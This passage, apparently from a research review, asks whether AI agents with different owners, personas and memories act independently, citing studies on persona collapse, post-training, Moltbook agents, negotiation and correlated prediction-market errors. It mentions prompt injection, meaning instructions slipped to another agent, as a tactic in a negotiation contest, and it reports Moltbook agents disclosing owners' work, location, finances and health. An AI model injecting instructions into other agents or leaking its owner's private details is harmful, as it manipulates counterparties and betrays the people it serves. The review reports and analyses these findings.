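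The 0.5% is hard to judge because Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the moral scenarios. If liberals and conservatives mostly agree about them, a low figure is correct. They also tested no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and most of their models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do better. The identical answers on 17 items are stronger evidence of a problem, since we'd expect at least a few of 1,144 people to disagree on any item.

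Owners may not make their agents more distinct by describing themselves in more detail. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that extra attributes can make personas more alike. They had models answer questions about advertising, web design and lifestyle under many personas, and averaged the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. On a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between two personas' activations fell from 14.4 when the personas gave only age and gender to 5.9 for the most detailed personas.

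The choice of attributes mattered more than the length of the description. When the attributes stayed the same and the description grew from a short table to more than 2,000 tokens, the distance between personas went up and down without a steady decline. Personas built from combinations that had proved stable, such as education with gender, were 15.8 apart on a similar model, compared with 5.9 for those built from unstable combinations.

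Similar activations can still lead to different decisions, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether personas disagreed more when the matching groups of people disagreed more about politics, moral dilemmas or the look of websites. The correlation between human and persona disagreement was 0.30 at best, and −0.37 for GPT-4o's ratings of websites. However, they selected pairs of groups that disagreed a lot. A correlation is usually weaker when all the pairs come from one end of the range, so these low values are weaker evidence than they seem.

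### Does a persona change only what it mentions?

These results would fit together if a persona mainly changes an agent's answers about the things the persona mentions. The ADHD personas mentioned the symptoms on the questionnaire, while Xiao and colleagues' personas mentioned personality traits but gave no opinions on the moral scenarios. If this explanation is right, a persona should have little effect on judgements about anything else.

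da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, provide a fairly direct test. They combined gender, income, politics and personality into 24 personas, ran 50 agents with each, and had all 1,200 rate 50 photographs of urban scenes on a scale from −2 (negative) to +2 (positive). None of the attributes has anything to do with streets or buildings. High-income personas gave an average rating of −0.04 and low-income ones −0.32. Progressives and conservatives differed by 0.10, and men and women didn't differ at all. Overall, persona explained about 0.8% of the variation.

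Most of the rest probably came from the photographs. By our calculation from the published figures, the ratings had a total variance of a little over 3, while ratings of the same photograph by agents with the same persona had an average variance of 0.21. That leaves more than 90% of the variance for differences between photographs and for personas that reacted differently to particular photographs, which the published figures don't separate. The photograph is a common input, like a headline. If it accounts for most of that 90%, the ratings of two agents with different personas would have a correlation not far below 0.9.

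The personas also seem to have had a common effect, making the average response to a photograph stronger. With a persona, 78% of the ratings were at one end of the scale or the other, compared with about 65% without one and 35% among people. The comparison is imperfect, because the agents without a persona were told to be impartial, which may have moderated their ratings. There were also effectively fewer than 1,200 distinct agents, because the 50 that shared each persona ran at a temperature of 0.1 with a fixed random seed, which made them close to copies.

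Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, studied actions instead of ratings. They built three text games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a fault in a company's computers and a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game an agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move somewhere else. Three models played all three games with ten personas, including a methodical one and one that prefers to learn through conversation. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the theft story. In two of the three stories, the favoured action was associated with failure for two of the three models, so good strategy alone doesn't explain these preferences.

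When agents have different owners, a change of story that reaches all of them is a common input. The ratio of 5 to 31 therefore compares the agents' average response to that change (β̄) with the differences in level between personas. It does not measure whether the change affects some personas differently from others.

Wang and colleagues found that personas changed behaviour a lot in every story, but differently each time. Within a single story, persona explained up to 64% of the variance on average, and in one game the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a program trained to recognize the ten personas from their behaviour in one story identified only 10.4% of them in another, where guessing would get 10%. An owner could get an agent that acts unlike other people's agents but doesn't behave as its persona describes.

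The personas that did affect behaviour consistently across stories tended to mention an action. The one that prefers conversation talked more than average in story after story, while a "big picture" persona had no consistent habits. When Wang and colleagues replaced the action words in one persona with abstract language and kept its psychological meaning, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. This supports the idea that mentioning an action matters, but Kim and colleagues' concert agents are a counterexample. One newcomer, told to "type rarely", still wrote 31 of a possible 32 messages on average. Another fan, described as a lurker who only speaks up for a favourite singer, wrote 9. A rule tied to a recognizable event may be easier for a model to apply than a vague frequency. If so, "never sell at a loss" should work better than "trade cautiously".

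*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) gives a small example of how agents handle decisions that their personas don't mention. Brennan and Cheong run 17 characters that share one model, one set of tools and one memory configuration. They asked two of these characters, a sceptic and a warm, earnest one, what to do about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. The two sounded very different, but both advised the user to talk to the coworker calmly and suggested nearly the same words. Only the sceptic added that the user should keep evidence and take it to a manager if necessary. On a second question, about a friend's weak novel, the two shared five of the eight pieces of advice that Brennan and Cheong counted.

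They describe this as a shared core with differences at the edges, as we'd expect if the personas affected style more than judgement. But they asked each question once, in one long conversation, and the shared advice is common sense that another model or a person might well have given. The differences can also matter, since a user who follows the sceptic may end up taking a folder of evidence to a manager.

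Brennan and Cheong ran into the same problem when they designed a group of research assistants for an archive of about 6,900 documents. They realized that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would search for much the same things, so they replaced the personas with search rules that specify where each assistant starts, how it builds a query and what it should ignore. That seems the right response, though they haven't yet published how much the assistants' results overlap.

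So the idea holds as a tendency, with exceptions. Income slightly shifted the ratings of streets, and some personas determined whether an agent solved a mystery, although the personas mentioned neither street ratings nor solving mysteries. The idea also doesn't explain the next result, in which the decision changes even though the persona's content stays the same.

### The same persona in a different format

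Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every persona described the same strategic player, who wants the highest payoff, in a paragraph, a bullet list or a table of labels and values. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 on DeepSeek-V3.2.

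The format mattered just as much against an opponent that always cooperates, where retaliation could not have magnified a small difference. Cooperating there earns 3 points per round and betraying earns 5, so two formats can differ by at most 2 points per round. The agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the paragraph, so they must have betrayed their opponent in almost every round, while those with the paragraph almost never did.

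Some format changes matter less. When Ye and colleagues changed how they presented the history of the game, cooperation usually shifted by less than 10 points. Still, the persona result means we can't assume that a difference between two owners' agents reflects a difference in what the owners want. Two people who want the same thing could get opposite behaviour because one of them wrote the instructions in bullet points.

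Accidental differences between agents are as good for independence as intended ones, provided they vary from owner to owner. But they are easy to lose, because a popular template could put everyone's persona into the same format, and an update to the shared model could change how much the format matters, since the four models responded to it very differently.

### Post-training as a possible cause

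A *base model* has only learned to predict the next word. Any later training, such as on chosen examples or rankings of answers, is called *post-training*. Post-training is an obvious possible cause of the agents' similar behavior, because it teaches a model to prefer some answers to others.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage. They had every version answer each prompt from 15 tasks 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished version that answers directly kept 34% of the base model's variety, and the one that reasons first kept 38%. Versions that skipped training on examples and rankings and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, kept 93% on average.

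The source of the examples seems to affect how much variety a model loses. The reasoning version lost 62% of its variety in the first stage, where all the examples came from two other models. The direct version, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, had lost only 38% at the same point. The comparison is imperfect because the direct version started from the reasoning version's weights and recovered some of the lost variety.

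In creative writing, the reasoning version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one coding task and 83% on a test of following instructions.

Other comparisons of base and tuned models had similar results. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured the variety of stories that begin with "Once upon a time" and found substantially less after tuning in every model family. Larger tuned models generally produced less variety than smaller ones. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) sorted Olmo 3's replies to people who wanted advice into five approaches. The reassuring approach rose from 27% of replies in the base model to 74% in the finished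 model. This rise appeared with each of the three language models used to sort the replies, but a fall in overall variety appeared with only one.

None of these experiments gave the model different personas, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues did, and they also tested base models. As they added attributes, the distance between personas shrank by about 35% in the base version of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 59% in the tuned version. For a 90-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 29% and 55%. So post-training worsens the collapse, but more than half of it is already present in the base model. This conclusion is uncertain because base models aren't good at following a persona, which is why Xiao and colleagues left them out.

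Training a model specifically to play characters doesn't seem to help. Xiao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with CoSER-Llama-8B, which starts from the same weights and is trained further on characters from books. The extra training lowered coverage of human personalities from 0.47 to 0.16, and similar training lowered a Qwen model's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. On the moral scenarios, though, CoSER-Llama-8B's answers were more varied than the original's.

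In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models playing up to 275 roles and looked for the main ways the activations differed between roles. The largest difference ran from roles such as ghosts and bards at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, and the models' default assistant character was almost at the consultants' end. The base version of one model showed nearly the same pattern, but they measured this by feeding it text that the tuned model had written, which may have made the two versions look more alike than they are.

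They conclude that post-training moves a model toward one region of the possible characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. That would fit the rest of the evidence reasonably well. A clearly described persona can move the model away from its default, as the ADHD personas did, while the default could still determine whatever the persona doesn't specify. But none of the experiments here tested this explanation on agents' decisions.

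Whether users can undo the narrowing with a prompt is disputed. Karouzos and colleagues write that it "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training. They tried switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which made no difference to variety, but they didn't try personas or other instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues' poet persona did make the most common ideas less dominant.

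More training can restore variety, but people may not want it. In the advice study, versions of Olmo 3 that learned to imitate human replies used the equivalent of 4.1 to 4.4 of the five approaches, up from 2.3. That is about as many as people used. Raters preferred these versions to the ordinary tuned model in only about a quarter of their rankings, because the new replies were often cynical or encouraged bad habits. A company that trains its model on what users prefer would therefore tend to remove this variety again.

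## What real owners' instructions and memory change

Researchers wrote the personas in those experiments and usually gave the model little more than a few sentences. Real owners add much more. After a few weeks of use, an agent's files can hold records of its owner's projects, complaints and past decisions, so two agents that started out alike may now differ.

The largest public record of such agents comes from Moltbook, the Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote, while people can only watch. Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March, according to Wilson and colleagues.

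Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, so their owners can configure them with the files described earlier. But every agent on the site, whatever model it runs on, also receives the same checklist from Moltbook. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an owner joins by having the agent install an instruction file. The agent then downloads the checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post.

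### Do agents resemble their owners?

Owners on Moltbook have to confirm that an agent is theirs by posting on X, which publicly links the two accounts. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these links to match 10,659 agents with their owners. They collected the agents' posts from Moltbook's first week and up to ten recent tweets per owner, leaving out the tweets that confirmed ownership. About 1.6 million agents had registered by then, but only 20,894 had ever posted.

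The researchers computed 43 features of each owner's tweets and each agent's posts. Six measured topics, such as how often crypto or trading words appeared, seven measured moral and political values, and twelve measured emotional tone. The other eighteen measured style, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters. The researchers then ranked the owners and the agents on each feature and correlated the ranks. For example, a positive correlation for crypto means that owners who tweet more about crypto tend to have agents that post more about it.

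The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features. When Luo and colleagues reassigned the agents to random owners 10,000 times, the real pairs exceeded the random ones on the same 37. So agents do resemble their own owners, but only slightly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the agents' ranks that the owners' ranks account for:

| Feature | Correlation | Variation explained |
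|---|---|---|
| Capital letters (highest of all 43) | 0.174 | 3.0% |
| Crypto | 0.166 | 2.8% |
| Negative sentiment | 0.153 | 2.3% |
| Trading | 0.117 | 1.4% |
| Median of all 43 features | 0.067 | 0.45% |
| Words about authority | 0.043 | 0.2% |
| Joy | 0.001 | 0.0% |

These figures probably understate the resemblance, because the measurements of both owners and agents are noisy. No owner contributed more than ten tweets, and half of the agents had posted at most twice. If only 30% of the variation in each measurement were genuine, a measured correlation of 0.067 would correspond to a true one of about 0.22, which would account for 5% of the variation. Resemblance may also be stronger on subjects that owner and agent both care about. The correlation between their political positions was 0.68 in the pairs where both expressed clear views, but these were a very select group of 29 out of 10,659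 pairs.

The agents' posts differed a great deal, but owners' tweets predict little of the difference. The rest could come from the choice of model, private files unrelated to the owner's tweets, or random sampling. Agents were also more positive than owners on average, scoring 0.45 against 0.13 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. An owner who is gloomier than most people therefore tends to get an agent that is gloomier than most agents but still fairly cheerful. The agents' higher average could come from a shared prior, although Moltbook's longer posts and friendlier conventions may contribute.

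All of this concerns level differences. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether agents with different owners react differently to the same event.

### Other explanations for the resemblance

Luo and colleagues think agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, and not only from explicit instructions. Their main evidence is that 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant among the roughly half of agents that had no public bio, and their median was slightly higher (0.074). However, an agent writes its own bio when it registers, so an agent without one may still have a long `SOUL.md`, which only its owner can see.

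They also found that pairs with similar style tended to have similar values and emotional tone. Long exposure to one person would explain this, but so would a single detailed instruction file, as they acknowledge.

Some owners may have written the posts themselves. Moltbook's documentation rules this out, but Luo and colleagues still looked for accounts with human habits, such as silence at night. Removing 942 suspicious accounts left 36 of the 37 correlations significant, and a stricter filter that removed 2,142 left 32. These tests work best on accounts with a long history. An agent that has posted twice has only one interval between posts, so a filter based on how much the intervals vary can't detect an owner who dictated both.

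Another possibility is that owners choose only the topic, and the topic determines the posts' other features. Posts about crypto, for example, may have their own vocabulary and mood. To test this, Luo and colleagues grouped pairs by which of the six topics they mentioned and shuffled the owners within each group. Of 30 significant correlations for features other than topics, 28 remained significant. But the groups are coarse. If one crypto owner asks for market analysis and another for complaints about losses, the difference in mood would still count as a transfer of personality.

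Owners also choose the model. If traders tend to pick one model and programmers another, differences between the models would look like differences inherited from the owners. None of these tests fully rules this out.

The direction of influence is also less certain than Luo and colleagues suggest. They argue that agents can't have influenced their owners because the tweets came first, but they collected each owner's latest tweets, including any posted after the agent joined. Owners who tweet about their agents' posts would produce the same correlation. The resemblance is probably real, but we don't know how much of it comes from memory.

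### What agents reveal about their owners

An agent that knows a lot about its owner can reveal it to others. Luo and colleagues used a language model to search all 44,588 posts for personal information about the owner that wasn't in the agent's public bio, and found that 34.6% of the agents had posted some at least once. Agents most often revealed details about their owner's work (27.3% of agents), followed by location (12.1%). Fewer wrote about their owner's finances (4.0%) or health (1.0%). One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts.

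The model flagged 14.0% of posts as containing such information, counting only high-confidence flags. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that 12% of these flags were wrong, but that 59% of the less confident flags, which the 14.0% excludes, were right. After correcting for both, and for the few posts the model missed, we estimate the share at about 18%.

Many of these disclosures are harmless. For example, a post counts as revealing the owner's occupation if the agent mentions helping its owner with Android development. Some disclosures may also be untrue, since an agent can invent details.

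Agents that resembled their owners more were only slightly more likely to disclose private information. A one standard deviation increase in resemblance was associated with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of a disclosure, or 3.4 points among owners with ten tweets, whose habits are easier to measure. Most of the risk therefore seems to come from giving an agent private information at all. Anyone hoping to make agents independent this way would have to accept that risk. Luo and colleagues warn that an agent negotiating with a seller could leak its owner's financial limits in the same way.

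### The owner's text against the model

Owners choose both the text and the model, so experiments are needed to separate the effects of the two. In the week-long test by Wilson and colleagues described earlier, the persona file affected the length of an agent's posts and comments more than the model did. Changing the operating rules and memory settings had even less effect, with average lengths between 66 and 93 words.

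However, the design favoured the persona. The oracle's persona file included an instruction to use few words, so the result mostly shows that the model followed it. These agents also started each session with a prompt reminding them to follow their `SOUL.md`, while the four agents that Wilson and colleagues used to compare models were told only to engage with the platform.

Agents with different personas no longer had the widest range in the number of forums they posted in, which is closer to a decision. They used 4 to 9 forums, while agents on different models used 1 to 8 and agents with different rules and memory settings used 4 to 11. The agent that used 11 had its memory wiped after every session, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that this kept it from settling into a habit. But the other agent without memory used only 5, and with one agent per configuration, either number could be due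 to chance.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran many more agents, in 214 simulated social networks of 20 to 40 agents each. They built each persona from a real Moltbook agent's name, bio and up to five earlier posts, and rotated five open models so that the same persona ran on different models. They measured how many comments an agent's posts attracted.

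| Models in the network | Variance explained by the model | Variance explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

When the predictions were tested on held-out data, the model's share was nearly the same, but the persona's fell to 3% with three models. With four models, knowing the persona made the predictions worse.

The model's share grows partly because of which models took part. Posts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments, and those from Mistral's Magistral-Small the fewest. Every network with four models included both, but only one of the ten possible pairs did. The number of comments received also depends on what other agents do, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about length.

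The text of the posts allows a more direct comparison. A simple program using only words and letter patterns identified the model behind a post 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. That gap is smaller than it looks, because guessing would be right 20% of the time with five models but only 2.3% with 43 personas. Roytburg and Ippolito also averaged the wording of all posts for each combination of model and persona. For 92% of these combinations, the most similar other combination had the same model and a different persona. Phrases such as "merkle root" and "audit trail" were typical of gpt-oss-20b.

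An agent's text reflects both its owner's instructions and the underlying model's own style, and which one dominates depends on what the owner writes. An instruction to be brief can outweigh any difference between models, but a bio and a few sample posts leave much of the model's style in place.

### Do agents on Moltbook have preferences of their own?

If owners gave their agents lasting interests, an agent's past activity should help predict which forums it joins next. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tried to predict which new forums agents would join in the tenth week from their activity in the first nine. A list of the ten most popular forums an agent hadn't yet visited contained on average 2.3% of the forums it used that week. Lists from a method that learns a profile of each agent from its history contained 1.5%, and lists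 based on the agent's public description contained 0.1%. The profile method did even worse for the most active agents, which had the longest histories.

This is evidence of weak individual interests, but the test can't detect an agent returning to the same forum every day, which would be the most obvious sign of a strong interest. Li and colleagues excluded forums that an agent had already used, as is standard for such tests, and the average agent had used about two. The public descriptions were also very short, with a median of 33 characters.

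Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar mismatch, with 97.9% of agents never posting in a forum that matched their bio. But on Moltbook, the forum a post appears in is a poor guide to its topic. In 92.5% of forums, all topics appeared in roughly equal proportions, so an agent can write about its favourite subject anywhere.

Their most useful evidence concerns the common input, Moltbook's instruction files. They used archived copies to identify six changes in 40 days. Agents ignored general advice, such as encouragement to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in early March, the number of posts per day halved. This is about the closest thing on Moltbook to a measured shock response, since agents with thousands of different owners changed what they did after the company edited one text.

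We can't tell from site-wide totals whether some owners' agents responded less than others. Agents were also leaving the site throughout this period, which would reduce posting, and the site enforces a posting limit that every agent has to obey. Still, nothing here suggests that differences between owners kept a change in the shared instructions from affecting the population.

### What memory supplies and what it loses

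Few owners will write down everything that matters to them, so an agent has to learn much of it by remembering past conversations. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can do this. They simulated four users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed. Each user had preferences about 14 of the agent's habits, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting, and some preferences differed between work and private life. Over 99 sessions, the users reacted when the agent got something right or wrong, without naming the settings they preferred. The researchers then put the agent in new situations where it had to choose.

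| What the agent could use | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search stored conversations | 49.9% to 50.0% |
| A memory file the agent reads in full | 59.2% |

Searching stored conversations was no better than having no memory, because the search looks for text similar to the current message. It finds earlier tasks on the same subject, but not the user's reactions to how the agent handled them. In one case, an agent had sent a reminder that the user didn't want. One of the search systems later retrieved the reminder without the user's objection, and the agent chose to send more reminders. In a sample of test situations, the three search systems gave the agent a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, while the memory file did so in 60 of 111.

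OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` is one of the more successful kind of memory files, but an agent using such a file can still apply a preference where it doesn't belong. When a preference differed between work and private life, the agent applied the setting for one to the other in 26.9% of cases.

For preferences that changed over time or differed between work and private life, most of the wrong choices were the same ones the model made without any memory. So when memory fails, agents with different owners tend to fall back on the same prior, which makes their mistakes correlated.

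Telling the agent the right setting corrected almost all of its choices, but its replies did not always follow the setting. For the five most difficult settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies complied even after the agent had chosen correctly. Most of the others included too much. The sample was small, with four simulated users whose reactions came from another language model, but the same pattern appeared in all four models tested as agents.

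### How much a full record of a person helps

Even perfect memory would help only if the model could use it. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied predictions by models that had detailed records of real people, including their demographics, personality tests and economic choices. In their main dataset 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions, and they answered some of them twice, about four weeks apart. The model had to predict answers that weren't in its records. Ahn and colleagues split each answer into four parts:

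answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average answer to a question. The person signal is how far someone's answers usually lie above or below average. The person-by-item signal is what is distinctive about a person's answer to a particular question. For example, someone may be relaxed about most risks but hate debt. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

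This resembles the equation for agents' actions in an earlier section. If each question were a news event, the item mean would be the average reaction to it, and the person signal would be the level difference α. Differences in the shock response β would be part of the person-by-item signal, because they make the gap between two people vary from event to event.

Consistent differences between people across items accounted for 6.4% of the variance around the item means, differences in how people responded to particular items accounted for 54.8%, and noise accounted for 38.8%. The model recovered about a third of the consistent differences but only a tenth of the item-specific ones. If this carries over to trading agents, a detailed file about an owner would reproduce how owners differ overall moderately well, but would do poorly at reproducing how they differ in their responses to particular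 situations, which matters more for whether the agents move together.

More data about a person improved the model's predictions a little. In a related dataset, the predictions explained 0.1% of the variance around the item means when the model was given nothing about the person, 2.2% when it was given their demographics and 4.4% when it was given their full record. The records contain more information than the model uses. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0%, although it could also learn from other people's answers to the same question.

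The model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about government policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. This fits the idea that a persona mainly changes an agent's answers about things the persona mentions, although Ahn and colleagues say they can't tell whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. An owner who wants a distinctive agent might therefore do better giving it a log of past decisions than a longer self-description, at least for recurring decisions.

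Further training on people's answers produced a less useful kind of variety. In one comparison, the spread of the model's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell by more than half. The simulated population looked more realistic as a whole, but each member matched the person it represented less closely. A market might still benefit if this variety extended to how agents respond to news, but owners would have agents that disagree with them.

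### When instructions affect a price

Bargaining is a better test than posts and surveys because an owner's instructions can cost them money. Earlier research on writing gave some reason to expect convergence. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and offered some of them story ideas from a language model. The writers who were offered ideas were free to use their own, but their stories were still more similar to one another than those of people who wrote without help.

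In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for buyer and seller agents, which then negotiated for them. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as those of people negotiating in the same setting. By matching each agent with different opponents, the researchers traced much of this variation to who wrote the instructions. This mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more.

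The writers' gender and personality helped predict the results even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so the agents weren't simply copying how their owners would have bargained. The writers also differed in what Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency", the skill of writing instructions that get an agent to pursue what its owner wants. Part of the variety therefore comes from differences in skill rather than goals. Differences in skill still make agents less alike, but they could shrink as people learn to write better instructions or copy them from others.

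A contest could speed up that copying. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Curhan and their colleagues invited people around the world to write a prompt for a negotiating agent, then ran a large tournament between the agents. The tactics that MIT Sloan says could be highly effective include reasoning step by step before replying and prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to the other agent into an ordinary message. Differences in prompts clearly mattered in this contest, but once everyone knows which prompts win, owners have a good reason to use the same ones.

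Instructions made much less difference in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace where the company's employees traded their belongings through agents. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and the answers went into their agent's system prompt. The agents traded in four parallel runs, two using only Claude Opus 4.5 and two mixing it with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

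Some participants wanted a friendly agent and others wanted one that would bargain hard. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on the prices agents got as sellers or paid as buyers. The choice of model did affect prices. Across 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The median price was only $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did.

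The two experiments may disagree because they varied different things. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote the instructions themselves, so their skill and judgement could affect the whole negotiation. In Project Deal, everyone went through a similar interview, and the reported comparison concerns only how tough the agent was supposed to be. The participants' user layers also included their asking prices, which presumably affected which deals were possible. A non-significant result among one company's employees also doesn't rule out a modest effect of tone. For a trading agent, a minimum price or a rule about when to sell would probably matter more than an instruction to be aggressive.

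## Shared errors, and what private information adds

A folding bike has no correct price, so it is hard to say whether an agent that sold one for $38 made a mistake. Questions with known answers allow a more direct test of independence. If agents on one model were independent, they would get different questions wrong, and a group of them would be right more often than its typical member. Most studies that test this give every agent the same prompt, so they show how much shared error per-user instructions would have to remove.

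### Ten traders on one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on the answers to questions. Each question came with one true and one false answer from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions. The agents started with $100 each and traded in random order over three rounds, seeing the current price before each bet.

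The agents' errors had an average correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right on 67.6% of questions, while an agent working alone was right on 70.2%. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better.

Agents that see a price can be influenced by it, so Begin and colleagues also ran agents separately on four models of similar size. Two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Runs of different models had a correlation of 0.40. Some misconceptions are probably common to all models, so the difference of 0.28 is a better estimate of how much the shared weights add to the correlation.

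### How preference training raises the correlation

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the same-model correlation to direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of post-training that uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point. The researchers compared published versions of the same models before and after DPO. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 on the 70-billion-parameter version. In a third pair it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version there was right only 54% of the time, close to guessing.

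These comparisons are good evidence that DPO raises the correlation, but it can do so without giving the model new misconceptions. Suppose a model leans toward the right answer on 70% of questions and toward the wrong one on 30%. If each run follows the lean 80% of the time, two runs' errors have a correlation of 0.32. If training raises the 80% to 95% without changing any of the leans, the correlation becomes 0.78. A vote among many runs would be right on 70% of questions in both cases.

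The results fit this explanation fairly well. The accuracy of single runs of the larger Tulu model rose from 68% to 78% after DPO, as expected if the runs followed the model's mostly correct leanings more often. Lowering Llama's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which also makes a model more decided, raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 but hardly changed its accuracy. More decided agents would still move a market more. If 80% of agents buy and 20% sell, the imbalance is 60% of the population, and if 95% buy and 5% sell, it is 90%.

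### Agents told to bet against the truth

In some of the markets, Begin and colleagues instructed part of the group to identify the true answer and then bet against it. These agents' errors correlated at −0.33 with the honest agents' errors. One line about the agent's goal therefore reversed the sign of the correlation, even though all the agents shared the same weights.

The opposed agents still depended on the same beliefs, since they had to work out the answer before betting against it. They are like the half of the population with a shock response of −1 in the earlier example, except that they followed the instruction imperfectly. A perfect reversal would have given a correlation of about −0.70. The correlation among the opposed agents was 0.34, so owners who all write the same contrarian instruction would get agents that tend to move together. Opposite bets cancel correct beliefs along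 with mistakes, and a market with five agents of each kind was right only 59% of the time.

Few owners want an agent that bets against its own conclusions. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, takes the opposite position from a buyer, but both want to be right about the company. If their agents make the same mistake about its profits, taking opposite positions won't correct that mistake.

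Giving the ten honest agents different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, also helped. Their correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as between different models, and accuracy rose from 70% to 73%. Giving them different temperatures instead lowered the correlation to 0.45, but accuracy fell to 66%. The roles therefore probably did more than add noise, although the margins of error are wide. Even with the roles, the ten agents were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

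### Errors that belong to the question

Fermi questions ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference gets through. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* analyses 2.5 million answers to such questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It measures errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2, and splits each error into three parts:

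error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on this question + the error of this run

Averaging many runs removes only the last part of the error. These leftover errors had almost no correlation between runs, so the runs were independent in that sense, but they scattered around the wrong number. The question-specific part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the median model, so averaging 30 runs was about as effective as averaging 1.10 runs with fully independent errors. Averaging 30 runs reduced the median model's error by 1.7%. If the runs had scattered around the truth, the error would have fallen by at least 74%.

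The same study reports correlations for two smaller sets of questions, which can be compared with the prediction-market result. We calculated the last two columns from the correlations.

| Task | ρ, same model | ρ, different models | Ten agents on one model are worth | Ten agents on different models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Fermi questions | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
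| Science Olympiad estimates | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Counting objects in containers | 0.73 | 0.37 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Switching models lowers the correlation by about 0.3 in every row, but most of the correlation remains in three of the four rows. These are mostly small models, and the Fermi models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the figures for current commercial models may differ.

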